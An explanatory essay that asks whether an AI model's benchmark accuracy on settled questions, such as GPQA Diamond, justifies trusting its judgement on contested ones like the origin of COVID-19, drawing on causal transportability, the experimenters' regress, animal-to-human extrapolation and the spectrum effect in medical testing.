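# Can AI performance on settled questions predict its judgement on contested ones?

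## What is a contested question, and why is AI judgement on it hard to measure?

Researchers measure artificial intelligence mostly by asking it questions whose answers they already know. People also ask the same systems questions that have no agreed answer, such as how a pandemic began, whether a post is hate speech, or how much risk a government should accept. This raises the problem of how far a high score on known answers is evidence in favour of a system's opinion on disputed ones. Hospitals and courts have faced the same problem since before computers existed, whenever they trust a person with a hard case because of a good record with clear ones.

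Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text and writes replies to requests. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists its score as 95.45% on 198 difficult science questions, or 189 correct answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answer 65% of these questions correctly, and skilled non-experts answer 34% correctly even with web access.

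In a small online poll, *the covid-19 virus originated from the chinese wuhan lab?*, the software company Opper asked four models to vote yes or no on that claim. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 voted No, and Grok 4.20 voted Yes. One question put to four models is only an illustration. Claude voted No because nobody has established a laboratory origin, a reason that doesn't rule one out. Grok voted Yes while granting that the case is "not conclusively proven". So the models disagreed partly about the virus and partly about how much proof a Yes requires.

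Someone who trusts Gemini's No because of its 95% is reasoning roughly that the model is right about nearly every hard science question, so it is probably right about the origin of COVID-19, which is also a hard science question. This reasoning depends on the transfer assumption, that a model is as accurate on disputed questions as on settled ones of the same type. Researchers can't test this assumption by marking the model's answers to disputed questions, because the correct answers aren't established.

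The scores also don't help much in choosing between models that disagree. Another version of Grok, Grok 4.6, scores 94.70% on the Vals AI leaderboard, one or two questions behind Gemini. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Models with similar accuracy on standard tests disagree considerably, and the choice of model can lead researchers to materially different scientific conclusions.

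### What a score is evidence of

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Most benchmarks have an answer key, also called ground truth, which is the set of answers treated as correct in scoring. A question is settled when people know its answer well enough, and agree on it widely enough, to score an AI against it. It is contested when informed people disagree and there is no agreed answer to score against.

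*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3% score answers at least partly by exact match with an answer key. It also found that 17.1% use an AI judge, and some use both methods. An AI judge is a language model that decides which answer, argument or party is right, or that scores another model's work. It can mark essays that can't be scored by exact match, but someone still has to check how well it judges.

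Calibration has two meanings. Calibration against decided cases means comparing a procedure's verdicts with cases whose outcome is known, and often adjusting the procedure to fit. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, mentions, for example, a scoring tool for disease outbreaks that researchers have calibrated on only a small number of cases. Probability calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the claims a system holds at 70% should prove true. An AI judge that matches nine in ten past verdicts but claims near-certainty every time does well in the first sense and badly in the second. Both kinds of calibration need known outcomes, so neither can be done directly on a contested question.

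Two further terms come from psychology and educational testing. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. If someone infers that the system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, that is a matter of external validity, and anyone can check it by giving the system those problems. Inferring that the system reasons like a human expert raises the question of construct validity. That inference may be right, but it needs much more evidence, because reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiad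 problems reveal little about.

The same gap exists between answering GPQA questions and judging how a pandemic began. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes GPQA as a respected test that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. A test of "scientific judgement" would first have to define scientific judgement, and benchmark designers are often unable to define the things they already test. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

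Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank the models more alike than two benchmarks of different abilities do. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, this often did not hold, because benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well as benchmarks with the same label. If a single general ability is behind all the scores, it might also help on contested questions. But benchmarks for safety concepts, which are closer to contested matters, often agreed only weakly even when they shared a label, which suggests that their designers meant different things by words such as "bias".

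### Four kinds of contested question

People disagree for different reasons, and what it would mean for an AI to be correct depends on the reason.

**The fact exists but the evidence is thin.** COVID-19 began in some definite way in or around Wuhan in 2019. A panel of 27 experts advising the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the evidence "suggests zoonotic spillover", meaning that the virus passed to people from animals (WHO, 2025). But the panel lacked much of what it needed, because China has not shared the hundreds of early genetic sequences that WHO asked for, or the details of work and safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories. No one has identified a first patient, and the question may never be settled (Axios, *We'll probably never know how COVID originated*, 2026).

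When evidence is thin, careful people can reach very different conclusions. According to NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey put the chance that the early cases would cluster around a Wuhan market by coincidence, after a laboratory leak, at 1 in 10,000. Weissman, a physicist, reaches odds that favour a research origin. Weissman first estimates how likely each origin was before considering the details. The viral family had caused one known natural epidemic in people, SARS, in about twenty years, so Weissman gives a natural outbreak a 1 in 20 chance in any one year. For a laboratory outbreak, Weissman multiplies the chance that a particular line of proposed research went ahead (about 0.8), the chance that it produced a highly transmissible virus (0.1) and the yearly chance of a leak (at least 0.1), and arrives at roughly 1 in 140. That makes a natural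 origin seven times more likely at the start. But an outbreak from this research would very probably have begun in Wuhan (0.8), and a natural one only rarely (0.01), which is a factor of 80 in favour of the laboratory. Dividing 80 by seven gives odds of about 11 to 1 for the laboratory, which Weissman lowers to about 5 to 1 to allow for doubt about the starting odds, before going on to other evidence.

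The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the inputs are disputed. Weissman acknowledges that no good historical record supports the 0.1 for producing a transmissible virus, and he calls it the main source of uncertainty in the starting odds. Worobey's figure is based on where in the city the early cases occurred, while this step of Weissman's calculation uses only the city. An AI asked the question would have to make the same sort of choices.

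A "correct" answer to a contested question could be one that matches what happened. It could also be one that assigns the probability the available evidence warrants, which a sensible adviser would aim for, though experts disagree about that probability too. A third meaning, which is easier to score, is that the system accurately reports how expert opinion divides. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) tried this on high-temperature superconductivity, where physicists hold competing theories of the mechanism. The overall spread of opinion extracted from the literature stayed stable when the researchers changed the prompt or the model. They add that this spread cannot show which theory is true, since how often a theory appears in the literature does not prove it.

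On some questions, such as whether human activity warms the climate, experts agree but the public does not. Anyone who accepts the expert consensus can use it as an answer key and score these questions like settled ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* could therefore report accuracy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change: 78.5% for AI judges given human-like personas, 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Although the claims are controversial, these figures measure agreement with the expert consensus, so they are not a measure of accuracy on contested questions.

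A model can also agree with the answer key for bad reasons. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models mostly hold to the scientific consensus when a user signals doubt, but that some do so only by accident. It also found that this accidental firmness does not carry over reliably to longer conversations or other subjects.

It is not always clear who the experts are. NPR reports that virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided about COVID-19 than American intelligence agencies are. If only the virologists count as experts, the origin of COVID-19 begins to look like a question that experts have answered and the public has not accepted. The evidence looks thin again if the experts include the agencies, or Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response and now thinks a laboratory leak more likely. Classifying a question as one type or the other therefore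 already involves taking a position in the dispute.

**The dispute is about values.** Two people could agree on the probability that research on dangerous viruses will cause a pandemic, and on how many lives the resulting vaccines would save, and still disagree about whether to permit the research. One of them may think it wrong to impose a small risk of catastrophe on people who never consented to it. More data would not resolve their disagreement. Some philosophers hold that there is a moral truth that one of the two has missed. On that view, an AI's answer can be correct in the ordinary sense, but nobody has an answer key to check it against. Others would call an AI's answer correct if it follows from the values of the person asking, or if it gives each side's reasons in a form that side would accept. An AI could meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

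**The concept is too imprecise to settle the answer.** People who have read the same post and share roughly the same values can still disagree about whether it is "hate speech". In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous word has several meanings. For example, "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word has one meaning without a sharp boundary, as "tall" does, since no particular height makes a person tall. Many disputed words are both. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

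"Correct" may then mean correct under a definition set by someone with authority, and answers can be scored against that definition. Without one, an answer can be at most one of several legitimate readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a single confident verdict can do harm in such a case, because it hides the other readings and bypasses the people who would ordinarily argue over them. By that standard, a model might do better to decline to choose, but a benchmark that scores by exact match would mark this as an error.

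### Contested is different from open

A question can lack a known answer without being contested in any of these ways. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was open for more than 160 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that can verify each logical step of a proof. No human could read it all. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They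 had run several independent checking programs. They had to certify the statement as well because a program can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Nobody needed to know how Claude scores on other tests to accept the result. For an open question of this sort, everyone accepts the same procedure for recognising an answer, and that procedure doesn't depend on who found it. Most mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, but their belief never counted as a proof.

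Outside mathematics, later events sometimes settle a disputed question. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a standing $100,000 bet offered by Rootclaim, a group that publishes analyses of disputed facts. The two sides can wait for the answer if it will come out eventually, and otherwise they debate in front of a panel of judges whom both accept. The origin of COVID-19 currently calls for a debate, though the answer might still come out if China released its records.

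### Who relies on the inference

When neither a proof checker nor the passage of time can show whether an AI's answer is right, users have little to go on except its record on other questions. Arbitration bodies are in this position if they let an AI decide disputes because it reproduces past awards. So are judges who ask a language model for the "ordinary meaning" of a legal term, a practice that Gur-Arieh and colleagues document.

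AI fact-checking is easier to measure on claims that have already been checked. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked chatbots about false stories that the company NewsGuard had already debunked, such as the claim that Ukraine, not Russia, had shelled a historic monastery. The chatbots did well. But a fact-checker's hardest work is on claims nobody has checked yet, and good results on one kind of checkable claim don't guarantee good results on another. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.

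Policy advisers rely on this inference both when they consult models on disputed questions and when they set rules for AI based on benchmark scores. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

AI laboratories want models to take over research, including research on AI itself. Some of that work can be checked, such as whether a program runs or whether a training method lowers the error rate. Whether a line of research is worth two years, or whether an argument that a new system is safe holds up, can't be checked this way when someone must decide. A laboratory that delegates those decisions is trusting that skill shown on checkable work extends to them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that it does not, and that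 the ability behind the Riemann proof extends little beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding.

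## What must be true for accuracy on settled questions to carry over?

Someone who trusts an AI on the origin of COVID-19 because it scored well on science questions is making an argument, though most of its steps usually go unsaid. Suppose the score is 90%. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The AI gave the right answer to 90% of the settled questions.
2. The contested questions have right answers too.
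3. Every type of contested question also occurs among the settled questions.
4. Within each type, the AI is as accurate on contested questions as on settled ones.
5. The types occur in the same proportions in both sets.
6. Therefore the AI is right about 90% of the contested questions.

Some disputes about values or vague words have no single right answer, and for those the argument goes no further. For a question that does have one, such as how a pandemic began, the claim about equal proportions looks the least plausible, since the kinds of question that people still argue about are unlikely to be the kinds that fill an exam. But the argument can do without that claim. Anyone who knows how common each type is among the contested questions can correct for the difference. The AI's accuracy on contested questions is then the sum, over all types, of its accuracy on the type times the type's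 share of the contested questions:

A = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

Each *a* is the accuracy measured on settled questions of one type, and each *c* is that type's share of contested questions. A type can be any group of questions that people can recognise without knowing the answers, such as physics questions or questions where the evidence points both ways.

Take an invented example with two types:

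| Type of question | AI's accuracy on settled questions | Share of settled questions | Share of contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided evidence | 98% | 80% | 10% |
| Mixed evidence | 58% | 20% | 90% |

The AI scores 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.58 = 90% on the settled questions. The formula predicts a score of 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.58 = 62% on the contested ones, which isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing if these are yes-or-no questions. The predicted score is lower because hard questions make up 90% of the contested set but only 20% of the settled set, while the AI's accuracy on each type stays the same.

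The prediction is also much less certain than the score it came from. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond (198 questions), a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the 58% score on questions with mixed evidence would be based on only about 40 questions, so its margin is about 15 points. Since that score now gets nine-tenths of the weight, the prediction of 62% could easily be as low as 48% or as high as 76%. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to rank models but have too few questions with mixed evidence to predict much about contested ones.

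The formula also works only if every type occurs among the settled questions. Suppose that 10% of the contested questions have one-sided evidence, 60% have mixed evidence, and 30% are of a kind that never appears in the test, perhaps because nobody has ever resolved one. The first two types contribute 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.58, or about 45 percentage points, and the third could add anything from 0 to 30. So accuracy lies somewhere between about 45% and 75%, and a better score on the settled questions can't narrow that range. If the AI at least matched a coin toss on the unfamiliar questions, the lower end would rise to about 60%. But it can do worse than a coin toss if something pulls it towards the wrong answer, for example if most of what people have written on the subject is mistaken.

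### Carrying results from one population to another

Demographers have used this arithmetic for about a century to compare populations with different mixes of ages. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim asked when it is legitimate. Their work concerns "transportability", by which they mean a licence to take causal effects learned in an experiment and apply them to a new population where nobody can repeat the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start with a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. To estimate the effect in New York, one takes each age group's effect from Los Angeles and weights it by that group's share of New York's population:

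P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The expression do(x) means that experimenters assign the treatment instead of observing who chooses it, and the star marks New York. The same formula gives the AI's accuracy if we replace the two cities with two sets of questions and age with the type of question.

*“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a statistician's review of Pearl's popular book on causation, disputes the book's claim that such problems used to look hopeless. Statisticians already had regression models with interactions, multilevel models, and poststratification, which reweights a sample to match a population. The objection is fair about the arithmetic, which Pearl and Bareinboim themselves note is old. Their contribution was to ask why anyone should expect the effect within an age group to be the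 same in both cities.

They show how this can fail with a small change to the example. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers know only each person's language skills, which vary with age but don't influence how the treatment works. The distribution of skills differs between the cities. If the cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire their skills younger, the Los Angeles result carries over without reweighting, but it doesn't if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the skills differ to choose the right formula. The effect at a given skill level may not carry over either, because a New Yorker with that level of skill may belong to a different age group from an equally skilled person in Los Angeles.

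"Mixed evidence" could be such a stand-in. Suppose the AI's accuracy actually depends on whether the answer appears in a textbook or review article. Among the settled questions with mixed evidence, 60% have answers that do, and the AI gets 70% of those right. It gets 40% of the others right, which gives the 58% in the table. If none of the contested questions with mixed evidence have answers in such sources, the AI's accuracy on them is 40%, and the prediction for the whole contested set falls from 62% to about 46%. This problem would not have been visible in the overall score or the score for mixed questions.

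A tester could instead sort the same questions by the AI's stated confidence. Suppose the AI claims to be sure on 80% of settled questions, and is right 97% of the time when it does and 62% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is again 90%. If it claims to be sure on 40% of the contested questions, which anyone can count without an answer key, its predicted accuracy on them is 76%. Sorting by evidence gave 62% for the same system and questions. If accuracy within each type were the same on settled and contested questions under both ways of sorting, the two predictions would match. So the assumption must be false for at least one of them, and the tester can't tell which from the scores.

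Pearl and Bareinboim handle this by drawing a diagram of what causes what in both populations and marking every point where the populations might differ. Leaving a point unmarked explicitly assumes that the same mechanism is at work in both. If every point is marked, no result can transfer, because the populations share nothing that anyone can rely on. They observe that the literature on external validity mostly lists threats and seldom states the conditions under which a transfer would be justified. They think this is partly because threats sound prudent while assumptions invite criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Many people who quote benchmark scores likewise act on the transfer assumption, though few would defend it outright.

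### When success fits two explanations

Another way to ask whether accuracy stays the same within a type is to ask what the AI is doing when it gets an answer right. It might be weighing the evidence, or it might be repeating the prevailing answer, whatever it is. A real system could do some of each, and which hypothesis is closer to real models is an empirical question. But comparing these two simplified cases shows what a test can and can't find out.

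Suppose someone considers it equally likely that a system repeats the prevailing answer or works the answer out. Suppose also that both hypotheses predict 95% accuracy on settled questions. Under Bayes' rule, each right answer multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, which is 0.95 divided by 0.95, or one. The odds therefore stay even however many right answers the system gives. Both hypotheses can predict the same accuracy because the prevailing answer to a settled question is nearly always correct.

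Suppose the questions are ones whose prevailing answer was later overturned, and the AI gets only the evidence that people had before the change. A system that weighs evidence might be right 60% of the time, because that evidence was often misleading. A system that repeats the prevailing answer might be right 5% of the time. A single success multiplies the odds that the AI weighs evidence by 60/5, or 12, which raises the probability from 50% to about 92%. A single failure multiplies the odds by 40/95, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 30%. The AI must be confined to the old evidence, because a system that repeats the prevailing answer would repeat the corrected one if it had read it, and both kinds of system would again be expected to succeed.

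Success on settled questions still has some value because it helps rule out other hypotheses. One is that the AI is guessing. On a test with four options, a guesser is right 25% of the time, so each right answer counts against guessing by nearly four to one. Another is that the AI contradicts the consensus out of habit. Such a system would do very badly on settled questions but very well on overturned ones, which testers chose because the consensus was wrong, so a tester who used only overturned questions could mistake it for a good judge.

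Failure on settled questions is more informative than success. If an AI can't reach the right answer when the evidence is plentiful and one-sided, there is little reason to trust its judgement when the evidence is thin.

### Instruments and substitute signals

Physicists face the same problem when they build an instrument to look for something nobody has detected before, so they first check it on something known. For example, a new spectrometer, which splits light into its wavelengths, should reproduce the Balmer series, a familiar pattern of lines in hydrogen's light. Allan Franklin's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists this check among the strategies that give scientists good reason to believe their results. If the instrument fails the check, they have good reason to question all its other readings.

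The sociologist Harry Collins thought this kind of reassurance was weaker than it looks. He argued that scientists count a result as correct if it comes from a good apparatus, and count an apparatus as good if it gives correct results, so neither can independently confirm the other. His main example of this "experimenters' regress" was the early search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. Nobody knew whether a good detector should have found something, because nobody knew what there was to find. Physicists could test a detector with a substitute signal, such as a pulse of sound with a known energy. But Collins argued that this gives no independent reason to trust the detector, because it assumes that the substitute is enough like the unknown signal.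 In his account, the scientific community settled the dispute by negotiation, influenced by careers and other interests.

Franklin replies that the physicists had good reasons for their verdict. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, but the pulses did not show up when anyone used Weber's preferred method of analysis. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might last longer than the test pulses and that his method was better at finding long ones. The critics therefore applied his method to their own data, and also looked specifically for long pulses, but still found nothing. A programming error had also created false matches between Weber's two detectors, and he reported matches between recordings made four hours apart. There is no formal rule for how many such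 errors are too many, but Franklin still considers the physicists' judgement reasonable.

He also considers the case unusual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he writes that the adequacy of the substitute signal is clear in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to establish it when it isn't clear. Collins himself described a case with no regress, in which a researcher struggled to build a type of laser. Everyone agreed that a working one would vaporize concrete, so it was always clear whether the laser worked.

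For an AI, the settled questions are the substitute signal, and Franklin's defence doesn't transfer easily. Physicists understand how a pulse of energy moves through a detector, which gives them grounds for treating a sound wave as a fair stand-in. There is no comparable theory of how a language model gets from a question to an answer. Unlike a detector, a language model may also well have read the answers before the test. The critics' method does transfer. When Weber said that the real signal might differ from the substitute in a particular respect, his critics changed the substitute in that respect and tried again. Similarly, a tester who suspects that an AI relies on textbook statements can look for settled questions that no textbook covers.

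Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, similarly argues that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for. Calibration therefore relies on earlier procedures, which rely on still earlier ones. In practice, physicists stop tracing this chain at some point and adopt tentative assumptions, which later results can force them to revise. This works well where later results keep arriving, but on a contested question they may not arrive for decades.

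Adjusting an instrument until it passes its checks can remove real but surprising results along with faults. The physicist Morpurgo was looking for particles with a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. At first his apparatus showed charges of any size, which conflicted with much earlier work. He moved two plates further apart, got only whole multiples of the electron's charge, concluded that the apparatus now worked, and reported no sign of fractional charges. Franklin thinks this was right, because only an apparatus that reproduces known measurements deserves trust in the search for new ones. The sociologist Andrew Pickering emphasised instead that Morpurgo stopped adjusting once his findings matched a theory he was prepared to accept. Developers who adjust an AI until it matches known answers may likewise be removing a fault, but they may also be training the system not to report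 anything surprising.

Galileo's telescope is a case where accuracy on checkable questions did carry over. Anyone could test a telescope on Earth by looking at a distant building and then walking over to it. Nobody could walk to Jupiter, where Galileo saw small points of light that he took to be moons. A crude early telescope might well have produced spurious spots there, even if it showed buildings accurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the missing reason to trust the telescope came from the observations themselves. The spots moved like a small planetary system, went through eclipses and obeyed Kepler's third law, under which the cube of a moon's distance from its planet, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every moon. A flawed lens might create spots, but it would be an extraordinary accident if they followed that law.

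A similar argument for AI would be useful, but it would have to show that the AI's answers to contested questions fit together in a way that error could not produce. This is difficult because a language model, unlike a lens, can produce an orderly false picture. It has learned from the writing of many people who try to be consistent, including some whose views are consistent but wrong. Coherent answers from a language model are therefore weaker evidence of truth than orderly spots were from a telescope.

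### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists can't deliberately expose people to chemicals that may cause cancer, so they test on animals and have thought hard about when the results carry over to humans. The simplest policy, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that what holds in rats holds in humans unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the less anyone knows about rats and humans, the fewer differences they can name, and so the more freely this policy lets them extrapolate. Ignorance helps defenders of AI judgement in the same way if they ask sceptics to prove that contested questions are different from settled ones.

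Checking that rats and humans are alike in the ways that matter would improve the inference, but it can also make the rat study unnecessary. Steel, in *Across the Boundaries*, calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To show that rats are a good guide to whether a substance causes cancer in humans, researchers have to know a lot about how it affects humans, and if they knew that much they might not need the rats. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simplified version. Suppose that X causes Y by way of Z in one population. To confirm that the same mechanism operates in a second population, researchers would have to learn that X causes Z and that Z causes Y there. They would then know that X causes Y there, and the first study would be redundant.

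Testing a model's accuracy on contested questions is circular, because marking its answers requires knowing the correct ones, and anyone who knew those would not need the model's opinion.

Steel proposes comparing the two mechanisms only at the points where they probably differ. He calls this comparative process tracing, and his main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. To find out whether humans resemble rats or mice, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase is similar in all of them, and if anything faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxify the product much more effectively than rats or humans. The poison also caused the same type of mutation in the cells of living rats and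 in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better guide, without tracing the whole process in a living person.

The method saves work because each stage of a process leads to the next. If every effect of the poison has to pass through one late stage, researchers can check that stage alone, since any earlier difference that mattered would show up there.

Steel's method suits an AI in one respect, because testers can run it on contested questions as often as they like. They can compare how it works on settled and contested questions where a difference is most likely, which is when it has no agreed answer to recall. For instance, they could remove a key piece of evidence from the material it receives and see whether its answer shifts, as it should if the AI weighs evidence. They don't need to know the right answer to run this test. But Steel's method supports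 only the conclusion that a cause which operates in one population also operates in the other. For an AI, that would mean that evidence influences its answers on contested questions. This would be useful to know, but it would not show that the 58% accuracy on settled questions with mixed evidence also holds for contested ones. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) raises a related objection, that different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern. Two AIs may respond to evidence equally often, but only one of them sensibly.

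Khosrowi has broader doubts about both Steel's method and reweighting formulas. Populations can differ in how common a factor is, how strongly it acts, or whether it acts at all, and reweighting deals only with how common it is. Extra tuition might strengthen the benefit of schooling in one country because it helps pupils review their lessons. In another country it might weaken the benefit because classmates look down on pupils who need help. Adjusting for how many pupils get extra tuition would then push the estimate in the wrong direction. Likewise, a long published literature might help an AI on a settled question, where it mostly records the evidence that decided the matter. On a contested question, the literature might mislead the AI because it mostly reflects which side wrote more.

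Steel's example was also favourable, because people had already eaten aflatoxin and some had developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has tried. Khosrowi's example is a plan to hand out free bed nets against malaria. In a region that has never had them, no data can show whether people will hang them over beds or use them for fishing. Khosrowi suggests asking people who live there, while admitting that they may misjudge or misreport what they would do. People testing an AI are better placed than the bed-net planners in one way, because they can easily observe its behaviour on contested questions. But the planners can eventually check their prediction by counting malaria cases, whereas for many contested questions nobody will ever be able to check the AI's answers.

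In a later paper, *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) argues that the circle is a matter of degree. The more researchers have to learn about the target directly, the less the original study contributes to the conclusion. A successful extrapolation has to answer the question that was asked, with adequate justification and accuracy, and the original evidence must make a real difference to the answer. This last condition matters to people who pay for expensive trials and hope to use the results in many places. It matters less to someone deciding whether to trust an AI, who could rely on close study of how the model handles contested questions even if that made its benchmark score irrelevant.

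### Starting from the contested question instead

In *Against external validity* (2018), the philosopher Julian Reiss argues that asking whether a result is "externally valid" encourages researchers to establish something about a convenient system first and then work out how to apply it elsewhere. He thinks they should start with a hypothesis about the thing they care about and ask what evidence it needs.

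When a conclusion depends on both a test and a step from the tested cases to the ones of interest, the two reliabilities multiply. For example, if the best direct study of humans would make a hypothesis 70% probable, and the step from animals to humans is 85% reliable, an animal study is worth using instead only if it is more than about 82% reliable. The same arithmetic applies to AI, where tests on settled questions are already very reliable. If the step to contested questions is 85% reliable, improving the test from 95% to 99% raises the product only from about 81% to 84%, and no test can raise it above 85%. Work on that step would therefore do more good than a better benchmark.

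Reiss distinguishes support for a hypothesis from warrant. Support is anything researchers would expect to see if the hypothesis were true. Warrant is the degree to which they are justified in believing it, and it grows as they rule out other explanations. Animal studies can supply support without any claim that animals resemble humans, because the International Agency for Research on Cancer has observed that every known human carcinogen properly tested on animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a substance causes cancer in humans, researchers would expect a positive result in some animal. But that result alone gives no warrant, since many other explanations remain.

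Good performance on settled questions supports the claim that an AI has good judgement on contested ones, since anyone would expect an AI with good judgement to perform well. But it gives the claim little warrant, because an AI that repeats prevailing answers would also perform well. More warrant requires evidence that this rival explanation would not predict, and such evidence is easier to find for more specific hypotheses. For example, rats and mice that breathed vinyl chloride developed a very rare liver tumour, and when doctors found the same tumour in exposed humans, few other causes could account for it. The hypothesis that an AI has good judgement is about as vague as the hypothesis that a substance causes cancer. A hypothesis specific enough to test is that the AI will lower its confidence in a laboratory leak if the early cases turn out to cluster around the market.

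Reiss's approach still requires an inference from settled cases to unsettled ones. The rule about carcinogens comes from substances whose effect on humans scientists had already established, and researchers apply it to substances whose effect is still in doubt. That inference is well supported because it rests on a long list of confirmed carcinogens. A similar rule for AI would need a list of systems known to judge contested questions well, and nobody has one.

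## How do settled questions differ from the contested ones?

A question enters an answer key only after someone has settled it, and people settle the easy ones first. Suppose researchers face 1,000 questions, half with one-sided evidence and half with mixed evidence. Every ten years they settle 80% of the remaining one-sided questions and 20% of the remaining mixed ones. After twenty years they have settled 660 questions, 73% of which had one-sided evidence. Only 6% of the 340 unsettled questions have one-sided evidence. The AI in the earlier example, which gets 98% of one-sided questions and 58% of mixed ones right, would then score about 87% on the settled questions and 60% on the unsettled ones.

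Those proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for the questions people ask AI. But doctors, legal scholars and lie-detector researchers have long had to test procedures on cases with known outcomes, and some have measured how unusual those cases are.

### Clear cases flatter a medical test

In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a diagnostic test can look better in a study than in a clinic if the study includes too narrow a range of people. Researchers now call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the cause in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree, with a cut-off that separates the sick from the healthy. For diabetes the cut-off is a fasting blood sugar of 7.0 millimoles per litre. Every measurement contains some error,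 and an error of 0.5 won't change the diagnosis of someone whose true level is 4 or 12, but it can for someone at 6.8. A test's accuracy therefore depends on how many of the people who take it are close to the cut-off.

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had a disease. When blood levels formed a single cluster, with many people near the cut-off, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two separate clusters, the figures rose to 98% and 99%.

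They also give a hypothetical example of how this affects a doctor's decisions. A study tests 40 hospital patients who have a bacterial throat infection and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports that the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the general population, the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one in ten of a doctor's patients with a sore throat has a bacterial infection, a doctor relying on the study's figures would expect a positive result to be right 78% of the time, when it would actually be right 50% of the time.

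Something similar happened with a blood test for bowel cancer, as Phil Gold, who helped discover the substance it detects, recalls in Gold and Goldenberg's *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)*. The first results came from patients with established cancer, and word spread that doctors had a definitive test. Larger studies then found that it missed cancers at an early stage, when a test is most useful, and gave positive results in people with other illnesses.

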